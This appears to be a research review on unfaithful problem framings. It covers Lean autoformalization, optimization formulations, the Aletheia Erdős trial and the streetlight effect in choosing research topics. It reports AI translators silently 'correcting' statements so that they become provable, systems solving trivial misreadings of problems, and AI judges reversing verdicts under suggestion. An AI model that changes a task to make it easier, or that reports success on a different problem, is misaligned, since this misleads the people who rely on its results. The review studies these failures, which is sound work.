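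All four fine-tuned translators often made silent corrections. Goedel, which handled valid steps best, had the highest rate. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, had significantly lower rates. Cornish and colleagues suggest that silent correction is a side effect of training models to produce correct Lean proofs. If so, selecting for success made the translators less faithful.

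Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the claim about planners, but it has weaknesses. The measure counts silent corrections as a share of all steps, so a translator that often produces nothing usable has fewer chances to make one. Goedel's high rate may partly reflect how seldom it failed to produce a translation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the general-purpose models also failed less often than most of the fine-tuned ones and still made fewer silent corrections. But they are much larger, and nobody trained two otherwise identical translators, one with a reward for provability and one without. Goedel also had the fewest detected failures overall among the fine-tuned systems, so someone who translated only valid mathematics would have good reason to choose it.

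### Testing what a statement implies

To rank framings by faithfulness, a planner would need a way to measure it. Mohammad and Sheikh propose testing a translation by checking its logical relations to other statements. A language model reads the English statement and writes probes, some that should follow from it and some that should not. Another model translates the probes into Lean, and a prover spends up to 30 seconds on each, trying to establish how it relates to the candidate translation. The method also checks which probes imply the translation, because a translation that claims too much still implies everything the original does.

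To sharpen the probes, the method makes faulty copies of the English statement, for example by swapping two quantifiers ("for every" and "there is") or dropping a condition. It then calls for probes that distinguish each copy from the original. The final score is a weighted share of probes that behave as predicted.

On translations with known errors, this method caught 89.6% of the faulty ones while wrongly flagging 3.0% of the good ones. At the same rate of false alarms, a language model that simply judged the translation caught 63.3%. Checking whether a prover could prove the statement caught 41.2%, which is to say that more than half of the faulty statements were either provable or no more suspicious than good ones. (The paper's abstract attributes the 41.2% to checking only that the statement is well-formed, but its results table gives 11.4% for that.)

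The same score can guide the choice of translation. Mohammad and Sheikh had a translator produce four candidates, kept the one with the highest score, and sometimes asked for a repair based on a failed probe. They report that this cut the share of unfaithful translations from 19.4% to 10.3%. With eight candidates, the share fell to 8.7%. Choosing among candidates without asking for repairs lowered it only to about 14%. Comparing more candidates made the chosen translation more likely to be faithful here, unlike in a ranking by predicted success.

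These figures should be treated with caution because the method was tested partly on the kind of errors it was designed to find. Simple rules produced the errors in the main benchmark, and similar rules produced the faulty copies used for the probes. The method still performed well on 384 translations that a model had written without deliberate errors. Its agreement with experts there was 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.81 between the experts themselves and 0.58 for the language-model judge.

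The approach also has a logical problem. In Lean, "*P* implies *Q*" is provable whenever *Q* is, so any two provable theorems imply each other. By that standard, the reversed version of the extreme value theorem is equivalent to the real one. The probes can distinguish them only because the prover is limited to 30 seconds and fairly simple tactics, which is enough to derive a close consequence but often not enough to prove a theorem from scratch. Mohammad and Sheikh trace 63% of the false alarms on the machine-written translations to the prover's limits, and expect stronger provers to help. However, stronger provers might also hide some of the errors the method now catches.

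The researchers concede that the method misses what they call convention drift, where a translation uses a different convention but every probe still behaves as expected. Their example is the theorem "every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective", which a translator stated for monoids, more general structures whose elements need not have inverses. This changes more than a convention, because the statement is false for monoids. For example, adding two non-negative whole numbers gives 0 only for the pair (0, 0), so the kernel is trivial, but (1, 2) and (2, 1) both give 3. The method still passed the translation, and only a separate check on the types of object in the statement flagged it.

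### Proving two different answers

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, use a narrower test that is easier to trust. Many problems have exactly one answer. If a prover can prove two different answers to the formal statement of such a problem, the statement must be wrong.

Suppose some children share 12 candies and each gets 4. There are 3 children. One translation in the study omitted the condition that each child gets 4 and required only that the number of children divide 12. Lean then accepted a proof that the answer was 3 and another that it was 6. Testing only the right answer would not have revealed the error, because the proof of that answer was valid.

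Lin and colleagues built this test into a prover that considers several candidate answers at once. During training, the prover earned a reward of 1 for proving one answer and 2 for proving at least two with the same proof. In a sense, this rewarded the prover for exploiting bad translations, because the researchers wanted to find those exploits. The training seems to have mattered, since in one comparison their small prover flagged 2.7% of statements, while a general prover about 70 times its size flagged 1.9%.

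The test flagged 1.8% of the problems when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the translations and 5.4% when three open-weight models did. But Lean had accepted a proof for only 46% of the open-weight models' statements, so about one in eight of those accepted statements was demonstrably wrong. The share was higher for harder problems. Further runs brought the total to 225 flagged statements, or 6.1%.

Lin and colleagues then showed all 225 statements to two AI judges, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. The judges agreed that 187 were unfaithful and 17 were faithful. When told that two values had passed and asked to explain why, both judges reversed their verdicts on all 17. They might have done so out of deference, so the reversal is weak evidence by itself. The two proofs are much stronger evidence of unfaithfulness, provided the problem has a single answer.

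The test misses any wrong translation that still has only one provable answer. If the candy problem had been translated with 3 candies each, the answer would have been 4, and no second answer would have revealed the error. The test also misses cases where a second answer exists but the prover fails to find it, and it can't be used on problems with several correct answers. The share of translations it flags is therefore a minimum for the share that are wrong.

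Leaving the answer blank for the prover to fill in has a different weakness, which is that the prover can repeat the question as its answer. Asked for all real *x* with *x*² = 4, it can answer "the set of *x* such that *x*² = 4", and Lean accepts this because it is true. Lin and colleagues let their prover propose new answers only where every candidate was a whole number or a finite decimal, which rules out such replies.

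### Locating every error

*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaithAlign, a benchmark that tests whether a model can identify what is wrong with a translation, which is more useful than knowing only that it is wrong. The model receives an English statement, its Lean translation, and the surrounding definitions and assumptions. It must link each English phrase to the corresponding Lean code, mark each link as faithful or unfaithful, and point out anything in one version that has no counterpart in the other. Four specialists spent about eight person-months annotating 460 items with 4,982 such links.

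One item comes from a linear algebra textbook whose theorems are meant to hold for both real and complex numbers, but the translation covered only complex numbers. The faulty translation appeared in an expert-curated benchmark before other experts corrected it, so people miss these errors too.

The main measure is defect F1, which combines the share of reported defects that are real with the share of real defects that the model reports, and gives partial credit for marking roughly the right words. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the eight models tested, at 47.8%. It found every defect in 34.3% of the faulty items, but in only 4.5% of items with two or more defects. On items with exactly two, it found one and missed the other 68% of the time, compared with the 48% its overall hit rate would imply if it found defects independently. It never matched most of the missed defects to anything, so it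 had more trouble looking in the right place than judging what it saw.

Yet Astra's overall verdicts, faithful or unfaithful, had a balanced accuracy of 93.1%. The two results are compatible because a single reported defect is enough to make an item unfaithful. A judge like this could be very useful to a planner that rejects faulty framings, but it is riskier for one that repairs them. A translator that fixes whatever the judge points out, and stops when the judge reports no more defects, may leave in place the defects that the judge is worst at finding.

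Feng and colleagues also tested whether models detect when they lack information. They removed the surrounding context from 146 items. This made 85 of them undecidable, because the English could reasonably mean either of two things and the translation was faithful to only one. Astra identified 28.2% of these as undecidable. It usually added an assumption and gave a definite verdict. When the researchers stated each meaning explicitly, Astra judged both versions correctly in 96.9% of cases, so the difficulty lay in detecting the ambiguity.

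Even a noisy judge helps if its errors don't favour easy framings, as the earlier arithmetic on adding a judge showed. None of these studies measured whether a judge's errors favour them. Feng and colleagues would need to compare how often a judge misses defects that make a theorem easier to prove with how often it misses defects that make the theorem harder to prove. In Case 177, the judge missed a change that made the proof trivial, but one case can't establish a tendency.

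### Optimization models with the wrong constraints

Businesses face a similar translation problem when they use software to plan deliveries, staffing or production. Somebody has to turn a description in words into an optimization model, which consists of decisions to make, a quantity to minimize or maximize, and constraints. A solver then finds the best decisions that satisfy the constraints. If the model leaves out a constraint, the solver can still return a valid answer to the problem as modeled.

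Guan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes*, include a small example. A golf course has to carry at least 80 guests using as few carts as possible. A golf cart carries 4 guests and a pull cart carries 1, and at most 60% of the carts can be golf carts. With *x* golf carts and *y* pull carts, the model is

minimize *x* + *y*, subject to 4*x* + *y* ≥ 80 and *x* ≤ 0.6(*x* + *y*),

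where *x* and *y* are whole numbers of at least zero. The answer is 29 carts, of which 17 are golf carts and 12 are pull carts. They carry exactly 80 guests. With 28 carts, at most 16 could be golf carts, and the course could carry only 76.

Suppose a language model formulates this problem but omits the 60% limit. The solver runs without error and reports an optimum of 20 carts, all golf carts. That is the smallest number that satisfies the remaining constraint, and it looks better than the correct answer of 29.

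Removing a constraint can never make the optimum worse, and it often makes it better. A planner that asked for ten versions of the model and kept the one with the best result would therefore tend to pick versions with missing or weakened constraints. Even if errors that loosened constraints were no more common than errors that tightened them, the planner would mostly keep the loosening errors, because the tightening ones make the result look worse. In this case, the link between a better score and lower faithfulness follows from the mathematics of optimization.

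Researchers usually test these systems by checking whether the optimum matches a known answer. That would catch the missing limit in the golf example, but not every error. If the model required space for 78 guests instead of 80, the solver would still return 17 golf carts and 12 pull carts, and the mistake would show up only when the numbers changed. In *ORGEval*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) likewise object to comparing optima because two models can agree on one set of data by coincidence and disagree on another.

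How often this happens depends on the AI system. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had specialists examine 6,292 optimization models written by 13 AI systems. For some systems, as many as 31.1% of the models with the right optimum still contained an error. One typical mistake is to write "at most two" where the problem requires "exactly two", which gives the same optimum if two happens to be the best number for the data.

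Training can use the same imperfect check. Guan and colleagues rewarded a language model for producing code in the right format whose result matched the known answer, without showing it expert-written formulations. It did slightly better on average than a system trained on expert demonstrations, and a human analysis suggested that it made fewer errors of meaning than before. So an imperfect measure of success can still improve faithfulness when it is tied to a correct answer. But the reward could not penalize a wrong formulation that produced the right number, and a new problem has no known answer to compare with.

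Wang and colleagues check structure instead. They turn each model into a graph in which one set of points represents the decisions and another the constraints, with lines showing which decisions enter which constraint. They then test whether the graph matches a reference model's. The results were completely consistent across random changes to the data, but the test rejects some models that are equivalent to the reference but written differently. It also requires a correct reference model, so it can grade AI systems on known problems but can't check a translation of a new one.

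In *Opt-Verifier*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to do without a reference. In their example, the task is to move as much water as possible from one end of a network of reservoirs to the other. A language model left out the requirement that the water entering each intermediate reservoir equal the water leaving it, which the description never mentioned, perhaps because it seemed too obvious. When asked to identify the type of problem and write out its standard form, the same model included the requirement. Opt-Verifier builds on this by having one AI agent describe the structure of the finished formulation and another compare that description with the structure expected from the original text. Another pair of agents puts the solution into words and looks for absurdities, such as a reservoir that releases more water than it receives.

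With these checks and a round of corrections, the system solved an average of 64.3% of problems across five benchmarks, compared with 50.6% for the best earlier prompting method and 32.7% for plain prompting. On the industry benchmark, the system solved 45%. The check on solutions would probably not have caught the error in the golf course problem, since 20 golf carts carrying 80 guests looks reasonable. Somebody would have to reread the description and notice the 60% limit.

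Li and colleagues' system, OptArgus, divides that rereading among specialized AI agents that separately examine the objective, the decisions, the constraints and the code, and a coordinator combines their findings. On the 6,292 machine-written models, its F1 score for detecting whether a model contained an error was 0.617, compared with 0.521 for a single agent doing all the checks. It also raised far fewer false alarms, reporting no errors in 85% of the models that experts had certified as correct, compared with 48% for the single agent. When the researchers planted one known error in a model, OptArgus named its exact type first in 40% of cases, and the single agent did so in 34%.

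## A field trial on 700 open mathematics problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran an AI system on several hundred open problems that mathematicians had written for one another. Most of its correct proofs answered questions that the mathematicians had not meant to ask.

The problems came from Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who posed a very large number of them. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website to catalogue them. By early 2026 it listed 1,179 problems, 483 of them marked as solved. The site's "open" label means little more than that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one.

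### From 700 problems to 13 answers

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave all 700 problems then marked open to Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model. Aletheia writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and a built-in verifier, which also works in prose, screens them. Human mathematicians then graded the answers that passed.

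| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own verifier | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and about the intended problem | 13 |

The graders marked the other 12 answers ambiguous, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the 63 correct answers, 50 (79%) solved a version of the problem that Erdős did not intend, often a trivial one.

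Most of the graders were not specialists in the relevant fields, and they quickly narrowed the pool to 27 candidates for the specialists. At least 36 of the 63 correct answers therefore never reached a specialist, presumably because non-specialists could see the misreading. The remaining cases were much harder, and the longest step of the project was checking whether the surviving answers were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem. That step substantially reduced the count, to 13.

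Even the 13 were mostly easy. For five, Aletheia found a published solution, and for another four it produced a solution that people later found in print. Only the other four seemed new, and two of those settled just one part of a longer question. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered Erdős-1089, and Erdős-397 was a variant of a problem from China's 2012 selection test for the mathematical olympiad. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. Looking only at successes therefore favoured easy problems as well as easy misreadings.

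### Where the misreadings came from

Most of the misreadings came from conventions. Bloom's site explains its notation and definitions, but the team had not given Aletheia those explanations, and it often confused two legitimate meanings of a technical term. "Convolution," for example, can mean additive convolution or Dirichlet convolution, and a question that is hard for one may be easy for the other. Both multiply the values of two functions over pairs of numbers and add up the products. To find the convolution at 6, additive convolution uses pairs that sum to 6, such as 2 and 4, while Dirichlet convolution uses pairs that multiply to 6, such as 2 and 3.

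Other errors were already in the problem statements Aletheia received. Some statements had been copied incorrectly onto the website or had lost a condition there, and others contained Erdős's own mistakes. Unfortunately, the paper doesn't break down the 50 by cause, even though the causes need different remedies. Supplying the site's definitions would have taken little effort and might have prevented most of the misreadings, but it would not have corrected mistakes in Erdős's text.

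Asher (2026) started the discussion *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem*, about the trial, on a forum for users of the proof assistant Lean. Kevin Barreto, a co-author of the trial, wrote that he had pushed for translating the answers into Lean, but the team decided against it because of the effort needed to check the translations. Joseph Myers pointed out that formal proofs would help separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 correct ones, but would be less useful for deciding whether the correct ones proved anything interesting. Ralf Stephan thought the trouble lay with Erdős, whose problems rest on hidden assumptions that often nobody could recover from his wording alone.

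### How strong the filter was

The 79% doesn't show that Aletheia prefers easy questions. Aletheia did not choose which problems it attempted, and Feng and colleagues attribute most of the misreadings to confusion over terms. An agent that misread problems purely by accident would produce the same pattern if the misread versions were easier to solve, as in the earlier calculation about filtering without a preference.

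The team did not report how many of the 700 problems Aletheia misread, including those where it failed, so we can't calculate how much easier the misread problems were. The table shows what different totals would imply, given 50 successes on misread problems and 13 on the others.

| Problems misread | Success rate when misread | Success rate otherwise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (10%) | 71% | 2.1% | 35 |
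| 140 (20%) | 36% | 2.3% | 15 |
| 350 (50%) | 14% | 3.7% | 3.8 |
| 556 (79%) | 9% | 9% | 1 |

The last row has no filter, because Aletheia misreads four problems in five and solves misread and correctly read problems equally often. This scenario seems unlikely to explain the result, but the published counts don't rule it out.

To measure the filter, researchers would have to go back to the failures. People have already read the 137 flawed answers, so the easiest start would be to record which question each one addressed. Researchers would also need a random sample of the 488 answers that the verifier didn't pass, since these make up most of the attempts. To detect a preference for easy readings, they would need to collect problems with two natural readings, where the intended one is sometimes the harder and sometimes the easier. Accidental misreadings should go in both directions, while an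 agent that prefers easy questions would err mostly toward the easier reading. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems for formal mathematics, recommends that evaluations take account of the exact target statement, the human interventions and the review history. Most of this work would be straightforward with such records for every attempt, including the failed ones.

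### Erdős-728: a missing upper bound

Erdős-728, which was not among Aletheia's 13 answers, shows how one missing condition can make a problem trivial. The problem is to find how large the gap *a* + *b* − *n* can be when *a*, *b* and *n* are whole numbers and *a*! *b*! divides *n*! (*a* + *b* − *n*)!. As written, *a* and *b* each had to exceed some fraction ε of *n*, and the gap had to exceed *C* log *n* for a given constant *C*.

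If ε is less than 1, setting *a* = *b* = *n* satisfies this. Both products are then *n*! *n*!, so one divides the other, and the gap is *n*, which exceeds any constant multiple of log *n* for large *n*. Erdős can't have meant to allow this trivial solution. He had already studied the stricter case in which *a*! *b*! divides *n*! alone, and shown that the gap is then at most about a constant times log *n*. The natural question was what happens for gaps of that size when the extra factorial is allowed.

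*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's public library of problems stated in Lean, gives the repaired statement. The new version considers only small ε and adds an upper bound, so the gap must lie between *C* log *n* and *C*′ log *n* for every *C* and every larger *C*′. Setting *a* = *b* = *n* no longer works in general, because the gap then far exceeds the upper bound.

The repaired problem required a real proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) explains the proof that Barreto obtained using GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem prover. Sothanaphan calls this the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system on its own. The proof sets *n* = 2*m*, *b* = *m* and *a* = *m* + *k*, so that *k* is the gap. The condition then becomes that the binomial coefficient C(*m* + *k*, *k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*).

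Kummer proved that the number of times a prime *p* divides C(2*m*, *m*) equals the number of carries when one adds *m* to itself in base *p*. For example, 3 is 11 in binary, and adding 11 to 11 produces two carries, so 2 divides C(6, 3) = 20 exactly twice. The rest of the proof is a counting argument, which shows that for every large *M*, some *m* between *M* and 2*M* produces enough carries for all the relevant primes at once.

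Restoring the bound still took some judgment about what Erdős wanted. Terence Tao observed that the same argument works for gaps much larger than log *n*, so it could have proved a stronger statement than the repaired one.

### Erdős-75: a flaw in the source

The missing condition in Erdős-75 was harder to notice. The problem asks for an infinite graph that needs ℵ₁ colors, where ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity, if no two connected points may share a color. For any ε above zero, every large enough finite piece of the graph, with *n* points, must also contain more than *n*^(1−ε) points with no connections among them.

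Aletheia answered yes, using a 2020 theorem by Chris Lambie-Hanson. The theorem gives a graph that needs ℵ₁ colors but whose finite pieces need very few. In Aletheia's version, a piece with 65,536 points needs at most seven colors, so some color covers at least 9,363 points, no two of which are joined by an edge. The number of colors grows so slowly with *n* that the largest color group eventually exceeds *n*^(1−ε).

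The proof is correct and solves a nontrivial problem. The website had copied the question accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. But outside experts told the team that Erdős had misstated his intended problem in that paper. He had stated it correctly in a 1982 paper with two co-authors and in another paper from 1995.

According to the trial's appendix, a stronger question from the same paper was missing the condition that the graph also have only ℵ₁ points. A different Google model had answered that question by building a graph with many more points. Comparing its answer with the website, or even with the paper the website cited, would not have revealed the error. Finding it required knowing the problem's history or checking the other papers.

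### Repairing the statements

Feng and colleagues said they would propose revised statements for the 50 problems. Such repairs are routine in the Formal Conjectures library, which holds 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures. AI provers regularly try to prove or disprove them. When a prover succeeds on an open problem, people first inspect the statement. According to *Formal Conjectures*, these inspections mainly turn up faulty statements.

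Treating an unexpected success as a warning about the framing is therefore a sensible use of the filter. Erdős-978, for example, is the question of whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by a certain power of any prime. Repeated attempts to formalize it showed that it needed several extra conditions. One excludes polynomials whose values are all divisible by that power of the same prime, since the answer for those is plainly no. Bloom regularly revises the wording on his site in response to such discoveries.

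Contributors had fixed 291 faulty statements by late 2026. About 87% of the faults arose in translation into Lean, 8% came from conventions that the source left unstated, and 5% came from the source itself. Only Erdős-728 was classified in the library as a mathematical error in the source. Conventions caused a far larger share of the trouble in the Aletheia trial, but the two sets of figures measure different things because Aletheia worked directly from the English, with no translation step.

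Provers will find a faulty statement only if the fault makes it easy enough for them to settle. An audit of 100 statements, drawn from solved problems and simpler supporting material, gives some idea of how often that happens. Of the 14 unfaithful statements it found, seven were at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove and three were weaker than intended. Most errors in this sample therefore did not make the problems easier to prove. On an open problem, however, a disproof also counts as a result, and a statement that is false by mistake may be easy to disprove. Counting the four unprovable statements along with the three weaker ones, as many as seven of the 14 could have offered an easy success.

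### Choosing the version that fits the problem's spirit

Some problems are so vague that repairing the statement doesn't settle what they mean. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) faced such problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* when they built a benchmark of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose the conjectures for their interest and difficulty. When a problem could be made precise in several ways, he picked the version that best captured its "spirit", which was usually the hardest.

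This is nearly the opposite of ranking by predicted success. It makes sense for Erdős's problems because difficulty is evidence of what he meant. If a leading mathematician thought a question worth publishing, a reading that a student could settle in one line is probably wrong. The argument is much weaker for something like the hospital's aim of helping patients recover, since nobody chose that aim for being hard. Even in mathematics, difficulty isn't enough to identify the intended problem, because an erroneous statement can be harder than the real one. Bloom qualifies his rule with "usually" and calls his selection very personal and subjective.

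An earlier sweep by AlphaProof Nexus, another Google DeepMind system, shows why the choice of version matters. It tried 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, including parts and variants, and resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom count these as results on seven problems, only four of them unambiguously settled. In one of the others, the word "density" was open to interpretation. The density of a set of whole numbers is the value that its share of the numbers up to N approaches as N grows. That share may not approach a single value, so mathematicians also define an upper and a lower density. The system disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, but left the lower density case open. For another problem, Erdős-138, it resolved only a variant. A variant can also be worth more than the original. The system settled Erdős-26 by disproving a weaker claim, which is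 a stronger result than disproving the original.

The benchmark fixes its statements in advance, and a checking program rejects any proof of a different statement. The benchmark's results also include every attempt, which addresses Tao's complaint about AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

### Results since the trial

Aletheia's success rate is now out of date. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes as simple to explain and mathematically deep. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* settled three more Erdős problems. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had also tried other major problems without success, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics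 Problems*.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had solved two of the 68 conjectures within the benchmark's budget of $300 per conjecture, and that four other models had solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five. The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), gives a total of 17 solved by all sources as of 29 October. Bloom had picked the problems for their importance, and most had received much attention in recent decades, so obscurity can't explain these successes.

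Many of the 17 came from a single release. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. A special case is also a narrower framing, but readers can see that from the label.

No one has published a count of misread problems in this release comparable to Aletheia's 50 out of 63. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, but Leech and colleagues write that, as of 10 October, no one had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to errors, which could be in the proofs or in the statements. The risk of misreading also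 varies widely between results. For example, the formal statement of a major theorem about the Riemann zeta function is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for an unnoticed mistake.

For several other prominent results of 2026, the formal statement existed before the proof. Formal Conjectures already contained the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomial maps, and the Hopf problem, a question about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere. When people announced solutions to both, others confirmed them by formally proving or disproving the statements already in the library. A solver can't change a statement to suit a proof if someone else wrote the statement beforehand, although it may contain a mistake, as with Erdős-728.

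## How scientists and organizations choose what to work on

Scientists, companies and public agencies also turn broad aims into narrower tasks, and several decades of records show which tasks they chose. They may pick a task because data on it already exist, because the work is cheap or easy, or because they expect to score well on it. These reasons often overlap, but only the last amounts to ranking tasks by predicted success.

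### One known ruby

In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) studied how information about one fairly good option affects a group's search for a better one. In their model, players take turns choosing among projects over two periods, and each sees which projects the earlier players chose. After the first period, everyone learns what the chosen projects are worth. Several players can choose the same project, and each receives its full value.

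One example has five players and five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15, so an unknown project is worth 3.6 on average. If nobody knows any project's value at the start, the players spread out over all five projects in the first period and then all move to the best one they found. Each player's expected total payoff is about 14.6.

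Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 6. A player who chooses it twice gets 12 for certain. A player who explores alone can expect 3.6 in the first period and 7.8 in the second, because there is one chance in five of finding a project worth 15 and the player can otherwise return to the known 6. That comes to 11.4, so every player takes the known project and ends up with 12 instead of 14.6. A player who did explore would lose 0.6 on average but would add 1.8 to what each of the other four could expect. Each player would like somebody else to explore, which economists call free riding.

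Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this in December 2024 with 180 participants, who played online in groups of five. Each round had five mountains, each hiding a topaz (60% of the time), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%). In one version, the gems were worth 1, 6 and 11. In some rounds, the players saw one of the gems before they started.

When that gem was a ruby, the share of hidden mountains that players explored was 39 percentage points lower than when they saw nothing. In rounds that contained a diamond, their chance of finding one fell by 56 percentage points. Group earnings fell by only about 5%, because players who stayed with the ruby collected its value twice. Seeing a topaz made no significant difference.

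Competition weakened the effect. When only three players could profit from the same mountain, seeing a ruby lowered the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 percentage points, a result on the edge of statistical significance. When only one player could profit from each mountain, seeing a ruby made no difference to exploration, because the players had to spread out anyway.

The players chose based on data. Nothing made the ruby's mountain easier to explore, and the score matched the players' aim, since they wanted money and the gems earned them money. The experiment therefore shows that accurate information can narrow a search, but it doesn't test whether people prefer unfaithful tasks.

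A lone planner also has no one to free ride on. Suppose one planner assigned all five workers in the numerical example and kept everything they earned. Knowing about the 6, it would send one worker there and four to the unknown projects, for an expected total of about 77. Sending all five to the known project would earn 60. Without the information, the planner could expect 73, so the same information that hurts the group would help this planner.

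A planner that ranked projects by predicted success could make the same mistake as the group for a different reason. The known project is certain to pay at least 6, while an unknown one has only a 30% chance of doing so. If the planner ranks each project separately by that chance, it will send all five workers to the known project in both periods, because the ranking doesn't include the value of what they would learn by exploring. Hoelzemann and colleagues didn't test such a planner.

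### Promising genes and convenient genes

The same researchers looked for the effect in the search for genes that cause disease. Scientists have more than 19,000 human genes to choose from, and they can all read one another's published results. The DisGeNET database scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. Hoelzemann and colleagues classed scores above the 90th percentile as breakthroughs, scores from the 60th to the 90th as middling, and the rest as weak. They then grouped diseases by the best gene scientists had found before 2000.

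Two rare diseases illustrate the pattern. In 1982, a study found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which causes extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. Much of the later research focused on APOA1, and scientists didn't identify the true cause, a gene called ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, an inherited disease of the colon, found only weak links, so scientists kept trying other genes. They found the cause in 1991, although a similar number of papers had been published on each disease.

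Across the whole dataset, diseases with a middling early gene were 10.5 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than diseases whose early genes were all weak, and breakthroughs took 1.7 years longer on average. The paper's abstract gives a gap of 16 points and its introduction gives a count of 3,864 diseases, but its tables cover 5,519 diseases and show a gap that large (16.5 points) only for the quarter of diseases with the fewest scientists. For the quarter with the most scientists, the gap was about 4 points and not statistically significant. This is consistent with the idea that competition helps, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap as large as in the less crowded fields.

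A disease with only a middling gene might have no better gene to find. To check this, Hoelzemann and colleagues looked at diseases for which scientists had found a high-scoring gene by 2019. Those with a middling early gene still had longer delays. The researchers also followed each disease over time and found that the number of new genes explored per paper fell by 24% of its average after the first middling discovery. It fell by 35% after a high-scoring discovery, but by then there was less reason to keep looking.

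The study also provides evidence that scientists choose human genes that are easier to study, such as the many with close counterparts in laboratory mice. Papers on these genes appeared 2.6 years earlier than papers on others, and scientists were about 27% more likely to have studied them before 2000.

Hoelzemann and colleagues used this convenience to test for cause and effect. If the genes that a disease shares with mice happen to include many middling ones, scientists are more likely to find a middling gene early, whatever else is true of the disease. They estimated that finding a middling gene early lowered the chance of a breakthrough by 60 points. That figure isn't comparable with the 10.5 points because the comparison group now includes diseases that already had their breakthrough before 2000, which by itself accounts for some of the difference.

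In this account, starting with the convenient genes can do harm even if they are no worse than the others, because scientists may find one that is good enough and stop searching. In the earlier model of selection, ranking by ease did no harm to faithfulness when the correlation *r* between ease and faithfulness was zero.

### AI and the range of scientific topics

AI may strengthen the pull toward existing data, because most AI methods need a lot of it. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; accepted by *Nature* in November 2025), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. They used a language model to identify papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts, and found 310,957, or 0.75% of the total.

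Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year, and received nearly five times as many citations, as those who did not. They also became research project leaders 1.37 years sooner. But papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers.

To measure that range, Hao and colleagues used another language model to turn each paper into 768 numbers that serve as coordinates, with papers on similar topics close together. They then drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from a field and measured the distance from each group's centre to its farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the typical distances.

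The range of each sample depends on a single paper, the one farthest from the centre. If three papers lie 2, 3 and 10 units from the centre, the range is 10, and moving the last one in to 5 would halve it (ignoring the small shift in the centre). AI papers were also more concentrated by a second measure, how evenly papers are spread over the map, which avoids this problem. They had a narrower range in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

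Hao and colleagues examined why AI use was higher in some topics than in others. The amount of available data appeared to be a major factor, while a topic's funding priority and earlier impact made almost no difference. This suggests that scientists who use AI choose topics by how much data is available. The extra citations may also give them a reason to choose by expected score, but the study doesn't show that anyone forecast citations when picking a topic.

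The study didn't measure how important the questions were, so the narrower range doesn't prove that they were worse. The data-rich topics may include many that deserve more work, and Hao and colleagues note that overlapping research can help with replication and produce solid practical solutions. Papers that share a method also tend to share vocabulary, which could place them closer together on the map even if their questions were just as varied. Comparing AI papers with papers that use another single method, such as X-ray crystallography, would help to separate the effect of shared vocabulary from a real narrowing of questions.

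The 4.63% also compares AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it. AI papers are less than 1% of the total, so the range of science as a whole could have stayed the same or even widened. The claim in the study's abstract that AI adoption shrinks the volume of topics scientists study is therefore too strong.

It is also uncertain whether using AI caused the career benefits. The study classed scientists as AI users if they had published AI papers, and people who publish a lot have more chances to do so. The advantage remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish the cause.

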